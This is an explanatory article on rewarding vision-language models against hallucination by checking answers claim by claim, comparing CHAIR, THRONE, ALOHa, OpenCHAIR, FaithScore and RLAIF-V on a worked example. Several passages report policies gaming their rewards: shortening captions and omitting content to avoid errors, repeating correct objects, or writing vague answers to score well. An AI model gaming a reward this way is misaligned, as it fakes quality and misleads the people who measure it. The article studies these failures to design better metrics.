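# Checking vision-language answers claim by claim to build hallucination rewards

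## Why hallucination rewards check claims one at a time

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and responds in text, for example by captioning a photo, reading a chart or answering a question about a picture. These models often hallucinate, meaning that their answers include content the image contradicts or does not support. One way to train against hallucination is to split an answer into small statements, check each one against evidence about the image, and turn the results into a reward, the number that a training algorithm is designed to increase.

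*FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes three parts that most of these models share. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, an alignment module maps those features into a form that the language model can use, and the language model handles the text. The language model has already learned a great deal about which things usually occur together. According to *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024), the models hallucinate largely because they rely on such common sense and stereotypes from their training text and neglect the details of the image.

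### A photo and an answer

Take an invented photo. A woman in a blue sweater sits at a table with a laptop and two cups, and a framed map hangs on the wall. There is no dog. The photo comes with an object list, the names of the objects that an annotator found in it: person, dining table, laptop, cup, chair. A vision-language model describes the photo like this:

> A woman in a red sweater sits at a table with a laptop and two cups. A dog sleeps under the table. A framed map hangs on the wall. She is probably working late to meet a deadline.

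The woman, the table, the laptop and the two cups are all there, and she is sitting at the table. The sweater is blue, so "red" is false. The second sentence is false because there is no dog. The sentence about the map is true, although the map is not on the object list. The last sentence mentions a deadline, which the photo neither shows nor rules out. Strictly, that makes the deadline unsupported, but Jing and colleagues would class the sentence as analytical, meaning that it interprets the scene rather than describing it, and would leave it out of the check.

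The two clear errors are of different types. *HalLoc* (2025), a paper on locating hallucinations word by word, defines an object hallucination as an object that is not in the image, such as the dog. An attribute hallucination gives a single object a wrong property, such as a colour, an action or a position in the frame, as with the sweater. A relation hallucination misstates how two objects interact or where they stand relative to each other. The answer has none, but it would if it put the laptop under the table. Under these definitions, the dog counts as one error, and its sleeping and its place under the table are not counted separately.

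Papers classify hallucinations differently. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) puts the number of objects at the object level and relations at the level of the whole scene, while Jing and colleagues give counts their own category. A wrong number of cups would be an object error in the first scheme and a counting error in the second. This difference matters when a reward treats types separately. Jing and Du, for example, train a separate reward model for each of objects, attributes and relations.

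### Three uses of a reward

The model being trained is called the policy. Given an image and a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training changes those probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, a reward function scores each one, and an update raises the probability of answers that scored higher than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored lower. The difference between an answer's reward and the expected reward, usually rescaled, is its advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Saying Less* that the extra models make PPO computationally demanding, which is part of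 GRPO's appeal.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It works on preference pairs, two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Write π_θ(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) for the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. DPO treats the following quantity as the reward:

r(y) = β log [ π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

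For a pair with better answer y_w and worse answer y_l, training minimises −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ), where σ is the logistic function. This trains the policy to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and β controls how far the policy moves from the reference. Claim checks are used before this training, to decide which answer is better.

Best-of-N changes no parameters. The model samples N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines DPO with best-of-N by training a model with DPO and then using that model's own r(y) to choose among 16 or 32 samples.

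### What a single score leaves out

The obvious way to get a reward is to show a capable vision-language model the photo and the whole answer and ask for a mark out of ten. Suppose the answer above gets a 6, while other answers to the same prompt average 7. Under GRPO, every token of the answer gets the same negative advantage, so the update makes "laptop" and "two cups" less likely as well as "dog". Jing and Du object that such sequence-level rewards are sparse for long answers and don't show which type of error occurred.

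Some of this should average out over many samples, because answers that mention a laptop and no dog will score well and the policy can learn the difference. But each additional claim is another chance of an error, so averaging also favours answers with few claims. Long and colleagues call this a shortcut, since the policy reduces hallucinations by making fewer claims.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows the shortcut in an experiment. A captioning model wrote eight captions for each of 10,000 images, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, and GRPO trained the model on those scores. Hallucinations fell quickly, but omissions rose and the captions became much shorter, most of all when the judge had no reference caption to compare against. The same Gemini model also counted the hallucinations and omissions on the 160 test images, using human-written captions as a guide,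 so the exact counts should be read with some caution, but the drop in length can be measured without a judge.

Whole answers are also hard to score accurately. Yu and colleagues note that even human annotators struggle to judge full responses, which mix many statements. In their tests, people agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs built from claim-level verdicts but only 66.7% of those built from one overall score.

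Judges do not always use the image, either. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 multimodal models score answers, then replaced the image with a black one and measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. The average was 0.049 for GPT-4.1 mini, about the same as a drop from 9 to 8.6. It was 0.082 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.912 for Gemini 3 Pro, so this failure varies widely between judges and the best ones mostly avoid it. Better judges do not remove the problem of shared blame, though. Captions still got shorter in the *ClaimDiff-RL* experiment, which used a Gemini 3 Pro model as the judge.

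### Style and length

When a judge scores a whole answer, features unrelated to the image can affect its verdict. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) paired a short correct answer with a long, well-structured wrong one. GPT-4.1 picked the correct answer in 4.38% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 23.33%. When both answers contained reasoning, the direction of the bias varied by model. GPT-4.1 did far better when the correct answer was longer, and Qwen3-VL-4B when it was shorter. These were reasoning problems, so the percentages do not carry over to image descriptions, but they make it hard to assume that a judge will ignore length.

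Reward models for plain text have similar weaknesses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them and found length bias in both directions, sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models, and a preference for confident wording. Their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. A policy trained on such a reward might well remove "probably" from the sentence about the deadline when it should remove the deadline instead.

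Even when every preference pair is labeled correctly, the policy can learn differences in style if one writer produced all the better answers and another produced all the worse ones. Yu and colleagues therefore sample both answers from the same model with the same prompt and settings, changing only the random seed, and filter the pairs until better and worse answers differ in average length by less than one word. To test this approach, they replaced the preferred answers with ones that human annotators had corrected. The corrected answers were more accurate, but after training with them, 25.7% of the model's responses contained a hallucinated object, compared with 10.1% after training with the sampled answers. They hypothesize that the human answers introduced shallow patterns that the policy learned instead of faithfulness.

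Answer length also affects best-of-N selection, because the DPO reward r(y) is a sum over tokens and tends to favour short answers. In a test with 64 samples per prompt, the selected answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. After Yu and colleagues divided the sum by the number of tokens, the selected answers were 3.9 words longer.

### The pipeline in four steps

Checking claims separately replaces one hard judgement with many easier ones. Nearly all the methods follow the same sequence, though they differ a good deal in detail.

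1. Extract the claims. A program or a language model splits the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. "The sweater is red" is one, and "there is a laptop" is another. FaithScore, the metric of Jing and colleagues, first separates descriptive from analytical text.
2. Obtain evidence. This can be an object list, the output of a detector (a model that names and locates objects), a written description, or the image itself.
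3. Verify each claim against the evidence. The verifier may be a simple lookup in the object list, a language model that reads the evidence as text, or a vision-language model that looks at the image.
4. Combine the verdicts into a reward, for the whole answer or for parts of it.

The main methods differ in the middle two steps. CHAIR, a metric Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares object mentions with a list, and CHAIR-DPO builds preference pairs from the resulting counts. FaithScore, FGAIF and RLAIF-V instead use a vision-language model to check each claim, so their verifier can also hallucinate. Jing and Du accept that risk because, they argue, a short verdict on one fact leaves much less room for hallucination than a long description.

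The last step determines how much of the original problem is solved. Yu and colleagues count the rejected claims in an answer and use the negative of that count as its score. This makes comparisons between answers more reliable, but the policy still learns from whole answers, and the verdict on the dog is never assigned to the word "dog". Jing and Du keep a separate reward for every sub-sentence. Before either method, *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) trained reward models on labels for sentences and parts of sentences, with each label placed on the final token of its segment.

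### A judge that sees no image

A text-only language model can check an answer's claims if the evidence is also text. In the example, someone could give the model the claims and the description "a woman in a blue sweater sits at a table, no animals in the room." That description contains enough information for the model to reject both the red sweater and the dog.

Several projects work this way, at least in part. According to Yu and colleagues, MMHal-Bench gives GPT-4 object labels and human answers to compare with a response. Their own benchmark, RefoMB, pairs every instruction with a carefully written description of the image, and its verdicts agreed with human ones in 96% of cases. *VisionThink* (2025) judges answers entirely in text against a known correct answer. It reports that language models judged more accurately than vision-language models, with no errors in a study of 1,000 cases.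 That result is a best case, because matching an answer to a known solution is easier than checking a free-form description.

Text can also help a judge that sees the image. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations when given only the image and the prompt, so its developers added human-written captions of the image to its input.

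*SafeCap* (2026) uses a related design with the roles swapped. The policy writes a caption, and a language model must answer a question about the image from that caption alone, after being warned that it cannot see the image. The quality of its answer contributes to the reward. This reward measures whether the caption is useful, but *ClaimDiff-RL* objects that rewards of this kind can hide which visual claim caused a success or a failure.

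A text-only judge depends entirely on the image description it receives. The object list for the example includes a person but no colours, so it gives the judge no grounds to reject the red sweater. It includes neither a dog nor a map, so the list alone gives the judge the same evidence about both.

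## Counting object mentions against an annotated list

A missing entry in an object list is informative only if annotators looked for that object. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) meets this condition by checking only a fixed vocabulary of objects. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built the metric on COCO, a dataset of everyday photos in which annotators outlined objects of 80 common types and other people wrote several captions for each photo. "Dog" is one of the 80 types, so a COCO photo without a dog label very probably has no dog in it. CHAIR ignores the word "map" because maps are not among the 80 types.

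### How CHAIR scores a caption

CHAIR works by string matching and needs no neural network.

1. A program splits the caption into words and puts each word in the singular, so "cups" becomes "cup".
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms and replaces it with the matching COCO type. "Player" becomes "person". Words without a match drop out.
3. It treats certain two-word compounds separately, so that "hot dog" does not also count as a dog.
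4. It builds the object list for the photo by combining the labels of the outlined objects with the objects that people named in their captions. These reference captions go through the same word matching.
5. It counts any object in the model's caption that is missing from the combined list as hallucinated.

The synonyms prevent false positives. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives the example of a reference caption that mentions only a puppy. If a model writes "dog", comparing the words alone would count "dog" as a hallucination.

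The object list combines COCO's labels with the reference captions because each source misses objects. COCO has a label for dining tables but none for coffee tables or side tables, and the word "table" maps to "dining table". With the labels alone, a model that correctly mentions a coffee table as a "table" would get an error if no annotator had outlined a dining table. A reference caption that mentions the table adds it to the list. Captions alone would also leave gaps, because people rarely mention everything in a photo. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, and they considered the extra errors not to be real hallucinations. Combining the sources only adds objects, so the list also includes occasional mistakes. If one person writes "dog" by accident, any model can mention a dog in that photo without getting an error.

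CHAIR has two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Lower scores are better for both. The *s* stands for "sentence", because captions in 2018 were single sentences. For longer answers, researchers apply the same formula to the whole response.

In the answer about the woman in the red sweater, the words that match a COCO type are "woman", "table", "laptop", "cups", "dog" and "table" again. Only the dog is missing from the object list, so CHAIR_i is 1/6, and the answer counts as one hallucinated response in CHAIR_s. "Sweater" and "map" are not in the vocabulary, so the metric does not penalise the false colour or reward the true sentence about the map. The score would still be 1/6 if the model corrected "red" to "blue", wrote "man" instead of "woman", or wrote "five cups" instead of "two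 cups".

Implementations differ in whether they count repeated mentions, which matters for training. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) defines the caption's objects as a set, so the table counts once and the score becomes 1/5. When every mention counts, a policy could improve its score by repeating objects that are in the image. Three more mentions of the table would lower the score from 1/6 to 1/9 with the dog still in the answer.

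### What CHAIR showed in 2018

Rohrbach and colleagues tested the captioning models of the time, which wrote one short sentence per photo. On the usual COCO test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around the output of an object detector, had the lowest rate. Its detector came from the COCO detection task, so the model had an advantage on a metric that uses the same object types.

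The study also contains an early warning about training on the wrong reward. CIDEr is a metric that compares a caption's wording with the reference captions, and self-critical training uses reinforcement learning to maximise it directly. Five models were available in versions with and without this training:

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIR_s before | CHAIR_s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
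| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

CIDEr went up in all five models. Hallucination went up in three of them, by far the most in TopDown. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises hallucinated objects too little. But some of the increase may come from beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences while generating a caption. The models kept five for the captions in the table. When the trained Att2In kept only one, its CHAIR_s was 10.8, the same as the untrained version's score with five.

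CIDEr can score a caption with a hallucinated object higher than a correct one. For one image, Neural Baby Talk described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. TopDown's caption left out the bench and was correct. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 and the correct one scored 0.54.

To test whether CHAIR adds anything to such metrics, Rohrbach and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate captions from five models for 500 photos from 1 to 5. CIDEr scores correlated with the ratings at 0.282. Adding 1 − CHAIR_s to CIDEr raised the correlation to 0.321, and adding it to two other text-similarity metrics, METEOR and SPICE, raised their correlations by about as much. The gain is consistent but small, and a correlation of 0.32 still leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

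Hallucinated objects came late in the sentence, on average at the sixth word of nine. The most common one in nearly every model was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Models that hallucinated more also tended to make the errors that a language model would make without the image. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked TopDown from naming any COCO object that was not in the photo, the words that had followed the hallucination changed 47.3% of the time. A hallucinated cat could lead to a hallucinated chair, for example, and CHAIR_i counts these as two errors although they have a common cause.

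### Long answers and coverage

Researchers still use CHAIR in 2026, mostly on answers far longer than those it was designed for. *Look Carefully* (2026) describes a common set-up in which models receive 500 random photos from COCO's 2014 validation set with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports CHAIR scores for four older open models, with and without a decoding method meant to reduce hallucinations. For LLaVA-1.5, the method lowered CHAIR_s from 48.3 to 40.4 and CHAIR_i from 14.1 to 9.6.

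So nearly half of LLaVA-1.5's ordinary answers contained a hallucinated object, compared with at most 17.7% of captions in 2018. This is weak evidence that LLaVA-1.5 is worse at recognising objects, because it writes much more. Suppose each object mention has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with n mentions then has at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

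With p = 0.1, that is 19% for two mentions and 65% for ten. Hallucinations tend to trigger one another, so real answers will not follow the formula exactly, but CHAIR_s should still rise with length even if a model's reliability per object stays the same. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) therefore reports CHAIR separately for answers of up to 64 tokens and up to 512 tokens.

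Length can also distort CHAIR in the other direction. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that a model could name one correct object in the entire test set, write "A natural scene" for every other photo, and get a perfect score. Someone would notice this in an evaluation, but a model trained on the score could learn to improve it by making fewer claims, so Nguyen and colleagues add a measure of coverage to their reward.

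Coverage is the share of the annotated objects that the answer mentions. The example answer mentions four of the five listed objects and omits the chair, so its coverage is 80%. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, the CC-Eval benchmark reports coverage alongside CHAIR. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also report both in *AMBER*, a benchmark built with new annotations instead of COCO's labels. They collected 1,004 images that models were unlikely to have trained on and listed all the visible objects, including background items such as carpets and floors. The vocabulary grew from 80 object types to 337.

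AMBER uses an ordinary language toolkit to find the nouns in an answer and discards any that are not in its vocabulary. Write R for the objects that remain and A for the annotated objects in the image. The two main scores are

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Hal, like CHAIR_s, is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object. Cog measures how many of the mentioned objects are on a separate list of absent objects that annotators thought a model might hallucinate in that image.

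AMBER averages its CHAIR score over responses, while the original metric pools all the mentions in the test set. If one answer mentions a single, hallucinated object and another mentions nine objects, all correct, the pooled rate is 1/10, but the average of the two answers' rates is 1/2. CHAIR scores from COCO and AMBER therefore wouldn't be directly comparable even if the two used the same images and vocabulary, which they don't.

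The results for GPT-4V and Qwen-VL show why one number isn't enough. GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR of the nine models tested, 4.6%, and the highest coverage, 67.1%. Yet 30.7% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 23.6% for Qwen-VL, whose coverage was only 49.4%. The better choice between them depends on whether the user wants fewer errors per object or more answers without any errors. Wang and colleagues also cut answers off at different points and found that coverage and the share of answers with hallucinations both tended to rise with length.

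### Where word matching fails

A longer vocabulary helps with missing objects but leaves the problem of synonyms. In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) describe a model that captions an image of a child playing the drums as a man playing the guitar. CHAIR finds no hallucination because "man" and "child" belong to the same synonym group and "guitar" is not in the vocabulary. In another image the model calls a goose a duck, and both words map to "bird". Coarse groups are necessary to match "poodle" with "dog", but they hide errors within a group.

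Matching single words also ignores their context. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, note that CHAIR can mistake the adjective "orange" for the fruit. AMBER has the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues add that the "water" in "water bottle" may count as a hallucinated object. Long answers are also harder to score because they contain speculation. Kaul and colleagues cite a description of a fruit store that mentions an appealing presentation "for customers". CHAIR maps "customers" to "person" and records a hallucination, although the answer does not claim that any customers are in the picture.

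If the metric were used as a reward, this kind of error would teach a policy to avoid harmless phrases. It would also teach the policy to treat "duck" and "goose" as interchangeable, which seems worse because more data from the same metric would not correct it.

A language model can deal with much of the context problem without seeing the image. Object HalBench uses one to extract the objects from an answer before comparing them with the annotations. In THRONE, a benchmark by Kaul and colleagues, a language model instead reads the answer and responds yes or no to a question about each COCO object type, such as "Is there a person in this image?" THRONE then compares the responses with the COCO labels.

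The language model can also misread the answer. Kaul and colleagues therefore use several models and several wordings of each question, and score an object type in an answer only if all the results agree. In a comparison with human judgements, this procedure made about half as many errors as CHAIR.

THRONE also deals with vague answers by combining precision P, the share of claimed objects that are present, with recall R, the share of present objects that the answer claims:

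F_0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

This formula gives precision more weight than recall. In the example, four of the five object types the answer claims are correct, and the answer finds four of the five on the list, so P, R and F_0.5 are all 0.8. An answer that mentions no objects has a recall of zero, so it can no longer get the best score. For its main score, THRONE computes precision and recall separately for each object type before averaging, so that common types such as people don't dominate the result.

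### Open vocabularies

THRONE still checks only COCO's object types. ALOHa and OpenCHAIR are designed to check any object an answer mentions, so they need another way to decide whether two names refer to the same thing.

ALOHa, a metric by Petryk and colleagues, first uses a language model to list the visible objects and their attributes in the answer and in the human reference captions. An object detector adds further objects to the reference list. The program then removes objects that the answer presents as uncertain, such as "possibly a Frisbee", and accepts "fork or knife" if either one is present. Finally, an embedding model turns each phrase into a vector, and an algorithm pairs the answer's objects with reference objects to maximize total similarity. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner. A low score indicates a hallucination, and the lowest score becomes the score for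 the whole caption.

The similarity scale makes "wolf" a smaller error than "potato" when the photo shows a dog, but it also makes some false details hard to catch. The language model would extract "red sweater" from the example answer, and that phrase would probably get a high score if a reference caption contained "blue sweater". Petryk and colleagues report a similar case, in which an electric guitar matched an acoustic one. Another drawback of using the minimum as a reward is that after one bad hallucination, further ones of the same severity don't lower it.

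Petryk and colleagues compared ALOHa with CHAIR on three datasets. HAT contains captions that experts labelled for hallucinations. FOIL takes COCO captions and replaces one object with a similar one, such as a bus with a car, and nocaps-FOIL does the same for images with objects outside COCO's vocabulary. The table shows how often each metric correctly identified a hallucinated object in captions that contained one.

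| Dataset | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| FOIL | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| nocaps-FOIL | 14.4% | 45.2% |

Both results on HAT are low, partly because the dataset includes wrong verbs and relations. FOIL is the best case for CHAIR because every replaced word comes from a known list, and CHAIR's simple lookup found the error about twice as often as ALOHa did. For training on COCO photos, an open vocabulary may therefore be worse than a fixed list if the errors that matter are swaps between common objects. Outside COCO, ALOHa has the advantage. Petryk and colleagues warn, however, that ALOHa is less accurate when its reference captions omit important details.

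OpenCHAIR, by Ben-Kish and colleagues, avoids the shortage of annotations for rare objects by writing the captions first. A language model generates captions with unusual objects, a parser selects those with concrete nouns, and an image generator draws a picture for each caption. The researchers removed about 3% of the pairs by hand, leaving roughly 5,000 images with 2,400 object types. More than half of these types appear at most three times. To score a model's answer, a parser extracts its objects, and a text-only judge decides whether an image with the original caption would contain each one. The hallucination rate is the share of objects for which the judge answers no.

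People then checked over 400 verdicts for each metric. Because most objects are not hallucinated, Ben-Kish and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real objects and the accuracy on hallucinated ones. It ranged from 0.930 to 0.945 for OpenCHAIR and from 0.774 to 0.899 for CHAIR, depending on the captioning model. The two metrics were tested on different images, so the comparison is not quite direct, but the OpenCHAIR judge scored higher despite the harder vocabulary.

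OpenCHAIR's main weakness is that its reference captions never describe everything in an image. The image generator may add a tree that the caption doesn't mention, and OpenCHAIR can then count a model's correct mention of the tree as an error. CHAIR rarely has this problem because COCO's annotators went through a fixed set of object types. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written reference with tools that check the image for the objects.

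*AdaIAT* (2026), which evaluates its method with OpenCHAIR, describes a version in which the judge can also answer "uncertain". Uncertain objects do not count towards the rate:

C_O = hallucinated objects / (hallucinated objects + real objects)

Suppose the only reference in the example is the caption "a woman works on a laptop at a table". A careful judge would call the framed map uncertain, which avoids penalizing a true statement. But the caption doesn't mention the dog either, so the judge has no more reason to reject the dog than the map. If it calls both uncertain, the score misses the dog, the answer's only hallucinated object.

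## Splitting a free-form answer into atomic claims

Object names make up a small part of a long answer. Jing and colleagues had annotators break 180 answers from two vision-language models into atomic claims. The annotators found an average of 11.3 claims per answer, while CHAIR found an average of 2.4 objects. The remaining claims concern colours, counts, actions and positions, as well as objects outside CHAIR's vocabulary. To check them, a program has to extract whole statements, and FaithScore, FGAIF and RLAIF-V all use a language model to do this.

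### FaithScore's two steps

FaithScore first splits an answer into sub-sentences at punctuation marks. ChatGPT then labels each sub-sentence as descriptive or analytical, following a prompt with worked examples. In one labelled answer, "The wooden ramp is placed on a sidewalk" is descriptive, and the next sub-sentence, "which is a common location for skateboarding", is analytical. FaithScore passes only the descriptive sub-sentences to the next step.

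This filter removes a lot of text because nearly half of the sub-sentences in the annotated answers were analytical. The share was small when the user asked for a detailed description and much larger when the user asked a complex question.

To test the labels, Jing and colleagues had three annotators label 1,382 sub-sentences and took the majority vote as correct. ChatGPT agreed with the majority in 90.74% of cases and LLaMA-7B, a small open model, in 69.75%. Showing LLaMA-7B the surrounding text made its labels more accurate on one model's answers and less accurate on the other's. Answers had 7.68 sub-sentences on average, so ChatGPT's error rate comes to about 0.7 wrong labels per answer. Some of these errors send the verifier an interpretation it can't check, and others leave a description unchecked.

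In the second step, ChatGPT breaks the descriptive sub-sentences into facts of five categories: entity, relation, colour, count and other attributes. One example in the prompt describes a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it, which becomes five facts:

- There is a couch.
- There is a cat.
- A cat is lying on a couch.
- There is a red couch.
- There is a velvet couch.

The annotators' instructions define how small a fact should be. An entity fact names one entity, a relation fact involves exactly two, and a colour, count or attribute fact describes one kind of entity. After annotators corrected ChatGPT's output by these rules, descriptive sub-sentences contained an average of 2.04 facts each.

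In a sample of 100 answers, Jing and colleagues also found that 2% of the facts ChatGPT listed had no basis in the answer. This rate is low, but it doesn't include facts that ChatGPT left out or listed twice.

### Other ways to split

RLAIF-V filters and splits the answer in one step. Yu and colleagues give a language model the user's question and the answer, and tell it to rewrite the facts as self-contained sentences, leaving out opinions and subjective statements. The question helps with short answers such as "Red", which can't be checked without knowing that the user asked what colour the sweater is. The prompt has no categories and no rule for how small a fact should be, so that is left to the language model.

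A second prompt turns each claim into a yes-or-no question for the verifier. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"

Running a large model on every answer would be slow, so Yu and colleagues trained a small one to do both jobs. They collected 2,000 outputs from Llama 3 70B for each task and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. Collecting the data took 1.2 hours and training took half an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. LLaMA-7B's poor result in the FaithScore test therefore doesn't rule out small models for this kind of work, since LLaMA-7B was an older model and was only prompted, not fine-tuned.

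FGAIF keeps FaithScore's sub-sentences but has no separate filter. ChatGPT extracts object, attribute and relation facts from each sub-sentence. If it finds none of a given type, the sub-sentence gets a third label for that type, distinct from "correct" and "hallucinated". Jing and Du train their reward models to predict all three labels.

### The example in ten claims

The answer about the woman in the red sweater could be split like this:

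| | Claim | Category | Depends on | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a woman. | entity | – | yes |
| 2 | The woman is wearing a sweater. | relation | 1 | yes |
| 3 | The sweater is red. | colour | 2 | no |
| 4 | There is a table. | entity | – | yes |
| 5 | The woman is sitting at the table. | relation | 1, 4 | yes |
| 6 | There is a laptop. | entity | – | yes |
| 7 | There are two cups. | count | – | yes |
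| 8 | There is a dog. | entity | – | no |
| 9 | The dog is asleep under the table. | relation | 4, 8 | no |
| 10 | A framed map hangs on the wall. | relation | – | yes |

Seven claims are true and three are false. The sentence about the deadline is left out as analytical, and RLAIF-V's prompt would probably exclude it too, as an opinion. Unlike CHAIR, this list includes both the wrong colour and the map.

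This split is also only one of several reasonable ones. Claim 9 combines the dog's sleep with its position, which would be two facts under FaithScore's annotation rules. Claim 10 could be split into three or four claims.

### One missing dog, several errors

Claims 8 and 9 are both false for the same reason. FaithScore's format can count the same error even more times, because its attribute facts repeat the object, as in "There is a red couch". If the answer had mentioned a small brown dog, "There is a small dog" and "There is a brown dog" would also be false. The penalty for inventing a dog then depends on how much detail the model adds.

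Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* by recording which claims depend on which. They study image generation, where a model draws a picture from a text prompt, and split the prompt into questions to check whether the picture matches it.

A language model builds the graph in three steps.

1. It turns the text into tuples. An entity is a single item, such as (dog). An attribute has two parts, (dog, asleep), and a relation has three, (under, dog, table). A fourth type covers properties of the whole image, such as bright lighting.
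2. It writes a yes-or-no question for each tuple.
3. It links each tuple to its parents, the tuples that must be true for the question to make sense. (dog, asleep) has the parent (dog), and (under, dog, table) has the parents (dog) and (table).

If the verifier finds no dog, the program skips the questions about whether it is asleep and where it is. Skipping them also prevents contradictory answers. Cho and colleagues report that models that answer questions about images may say there is no motorcycle and then say that the motorcycle is blue. In a hallucination reward, this mistake would give the policy credit for details about a dog that isn't in the image.

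Experts checked the questions for 30 prompts. They judged 96.5% atomic, compared with 78.5% for an earlier method called TIFA, and 97.5% free of duplicates, compared with 65.4% for TIFA. All the dependencies were valid. But the prompts included phrases like "A Christmas tree with lights and teddy bear", and a long answer full of pronouns would probably be harder to split.

The benefit of careful splitting seems to depend a good deal on the model that answers the questions. With PaLI, a vision-language model from Google, as the verifier, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the automatic scores and human ratings rose from 0.323 with TIFA's questions to 0.458 with the new ones. With InstructBLIP, it rose only from 0.360 to 0.364.

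A method that skips questions must also decide how to score them. *FIHA* (2024) applies the same graph to hallucination in vision-language models and has the tested model answer the questions. If the model is wrong about whether an object exists, FIHA also counts every question that depends on that answer as wrong.

Used in a reward, FIHA's rule would penalise a detailed hallucination more than a brief one. Two unrelated mistakes, such as a wrong colour and a wrong count, could then be penalised less than one hallucinated dog with a collar and a sleeping place. If the reward ignores the dependent claims, the dog counts as one error however much the answer says about it. Ignoring them seems the better default for training, since the details disappear anyway once the policy stops hallucinating the dog.

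### Lost referents

Splitting an answer at punctuation can separate a pronoun from its noun. The instructions for FaithScore's annotators include the answer "The skateboard is positioned on a ramp, with the skateboarder standing on it." The second sub-sentence doesn't show what "it" refers to, and even in the full sentence "it" could be the skateboard or the ramp. The extracted fact puts the skateboarder on the skateboard. If the photo showed the skateboarder standing on the ramp beside the board, the verifier would reject a claim that the answer may not have made.

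FGAIF reduces the problem by giving ChatGPT all the other sub-sentences as context, and RLAIF-V does so by asking for self-contained sentences. But a noun alone doesn't always identify who the claim is about. Suppose the example photo had a second woman by the window, and the answer correctly said that she was holding a phone. "The woman is holding a phone" would be true of one woman and false of the other. "The woman by the window is holding a phone" removes the ambiguity, but the claim now also includes her position, and the verifier could reject it for that rather than for the phone.

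Researchers who check text against documents have the same difficulty. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites earlier work by Gunjal and Durrett on the trade-off between keeping a claim minimal and keeping its context. One of the set-ups it tests keeps the small claims but verifies each one a second time with the full original statement next to it. An image verifier could do the same, but it would then see the rest of the answer, including any hallucinations.

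### Presuppositions and negation

Some claims are only implied. "The two suitcases in the image are black" assumes that there are suitcases. From this sentence, ChatGPT extracted "There are two suitcases" twice and "The suitcases are black" once. Jing and colleagues note that an annotator should delete the repeat and add "There are suitcases." Without that entity fact, the count is marked false whether the photo shows one suitcase or none, although the second error is worse. The repeat also matters in FaithScore, which averages over facts, so a duplicated error counts twice. It would make no difference in FGAIF, where one false fact is enough to flag a sub-sentence.

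A splitter can also infer too much. FaithScore's prompt includes a worked example with a caption about motorcyclists parked outside "a Polish gathering spot for women". The sample answer includes "There is women" and "The woman is in a spot", but the caption doesn't claim that any women are present. A language model that copies this pattern would turn a place's purpose into a claim about who is there. CHAIR makes the same mistake with the fruit store's "customers".

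The user's question can contain presuppositions as well. RLAIF-V prompts its splitter for the facts in the "question-answer pair". Suppose a user asks what breed the dog under the table is, and the policy correctly replies that there is no dog. If the splitter took "There is a dog under the table" from the question, the reward would penalise the policy for the user's mistake. *TriQua* (2026), a method for checking text, uses a stricter prompt that forbids splitting the question or the context. It allows a claim to use them only when the answer is a phrase too short to form a fact by itself, such as a name.

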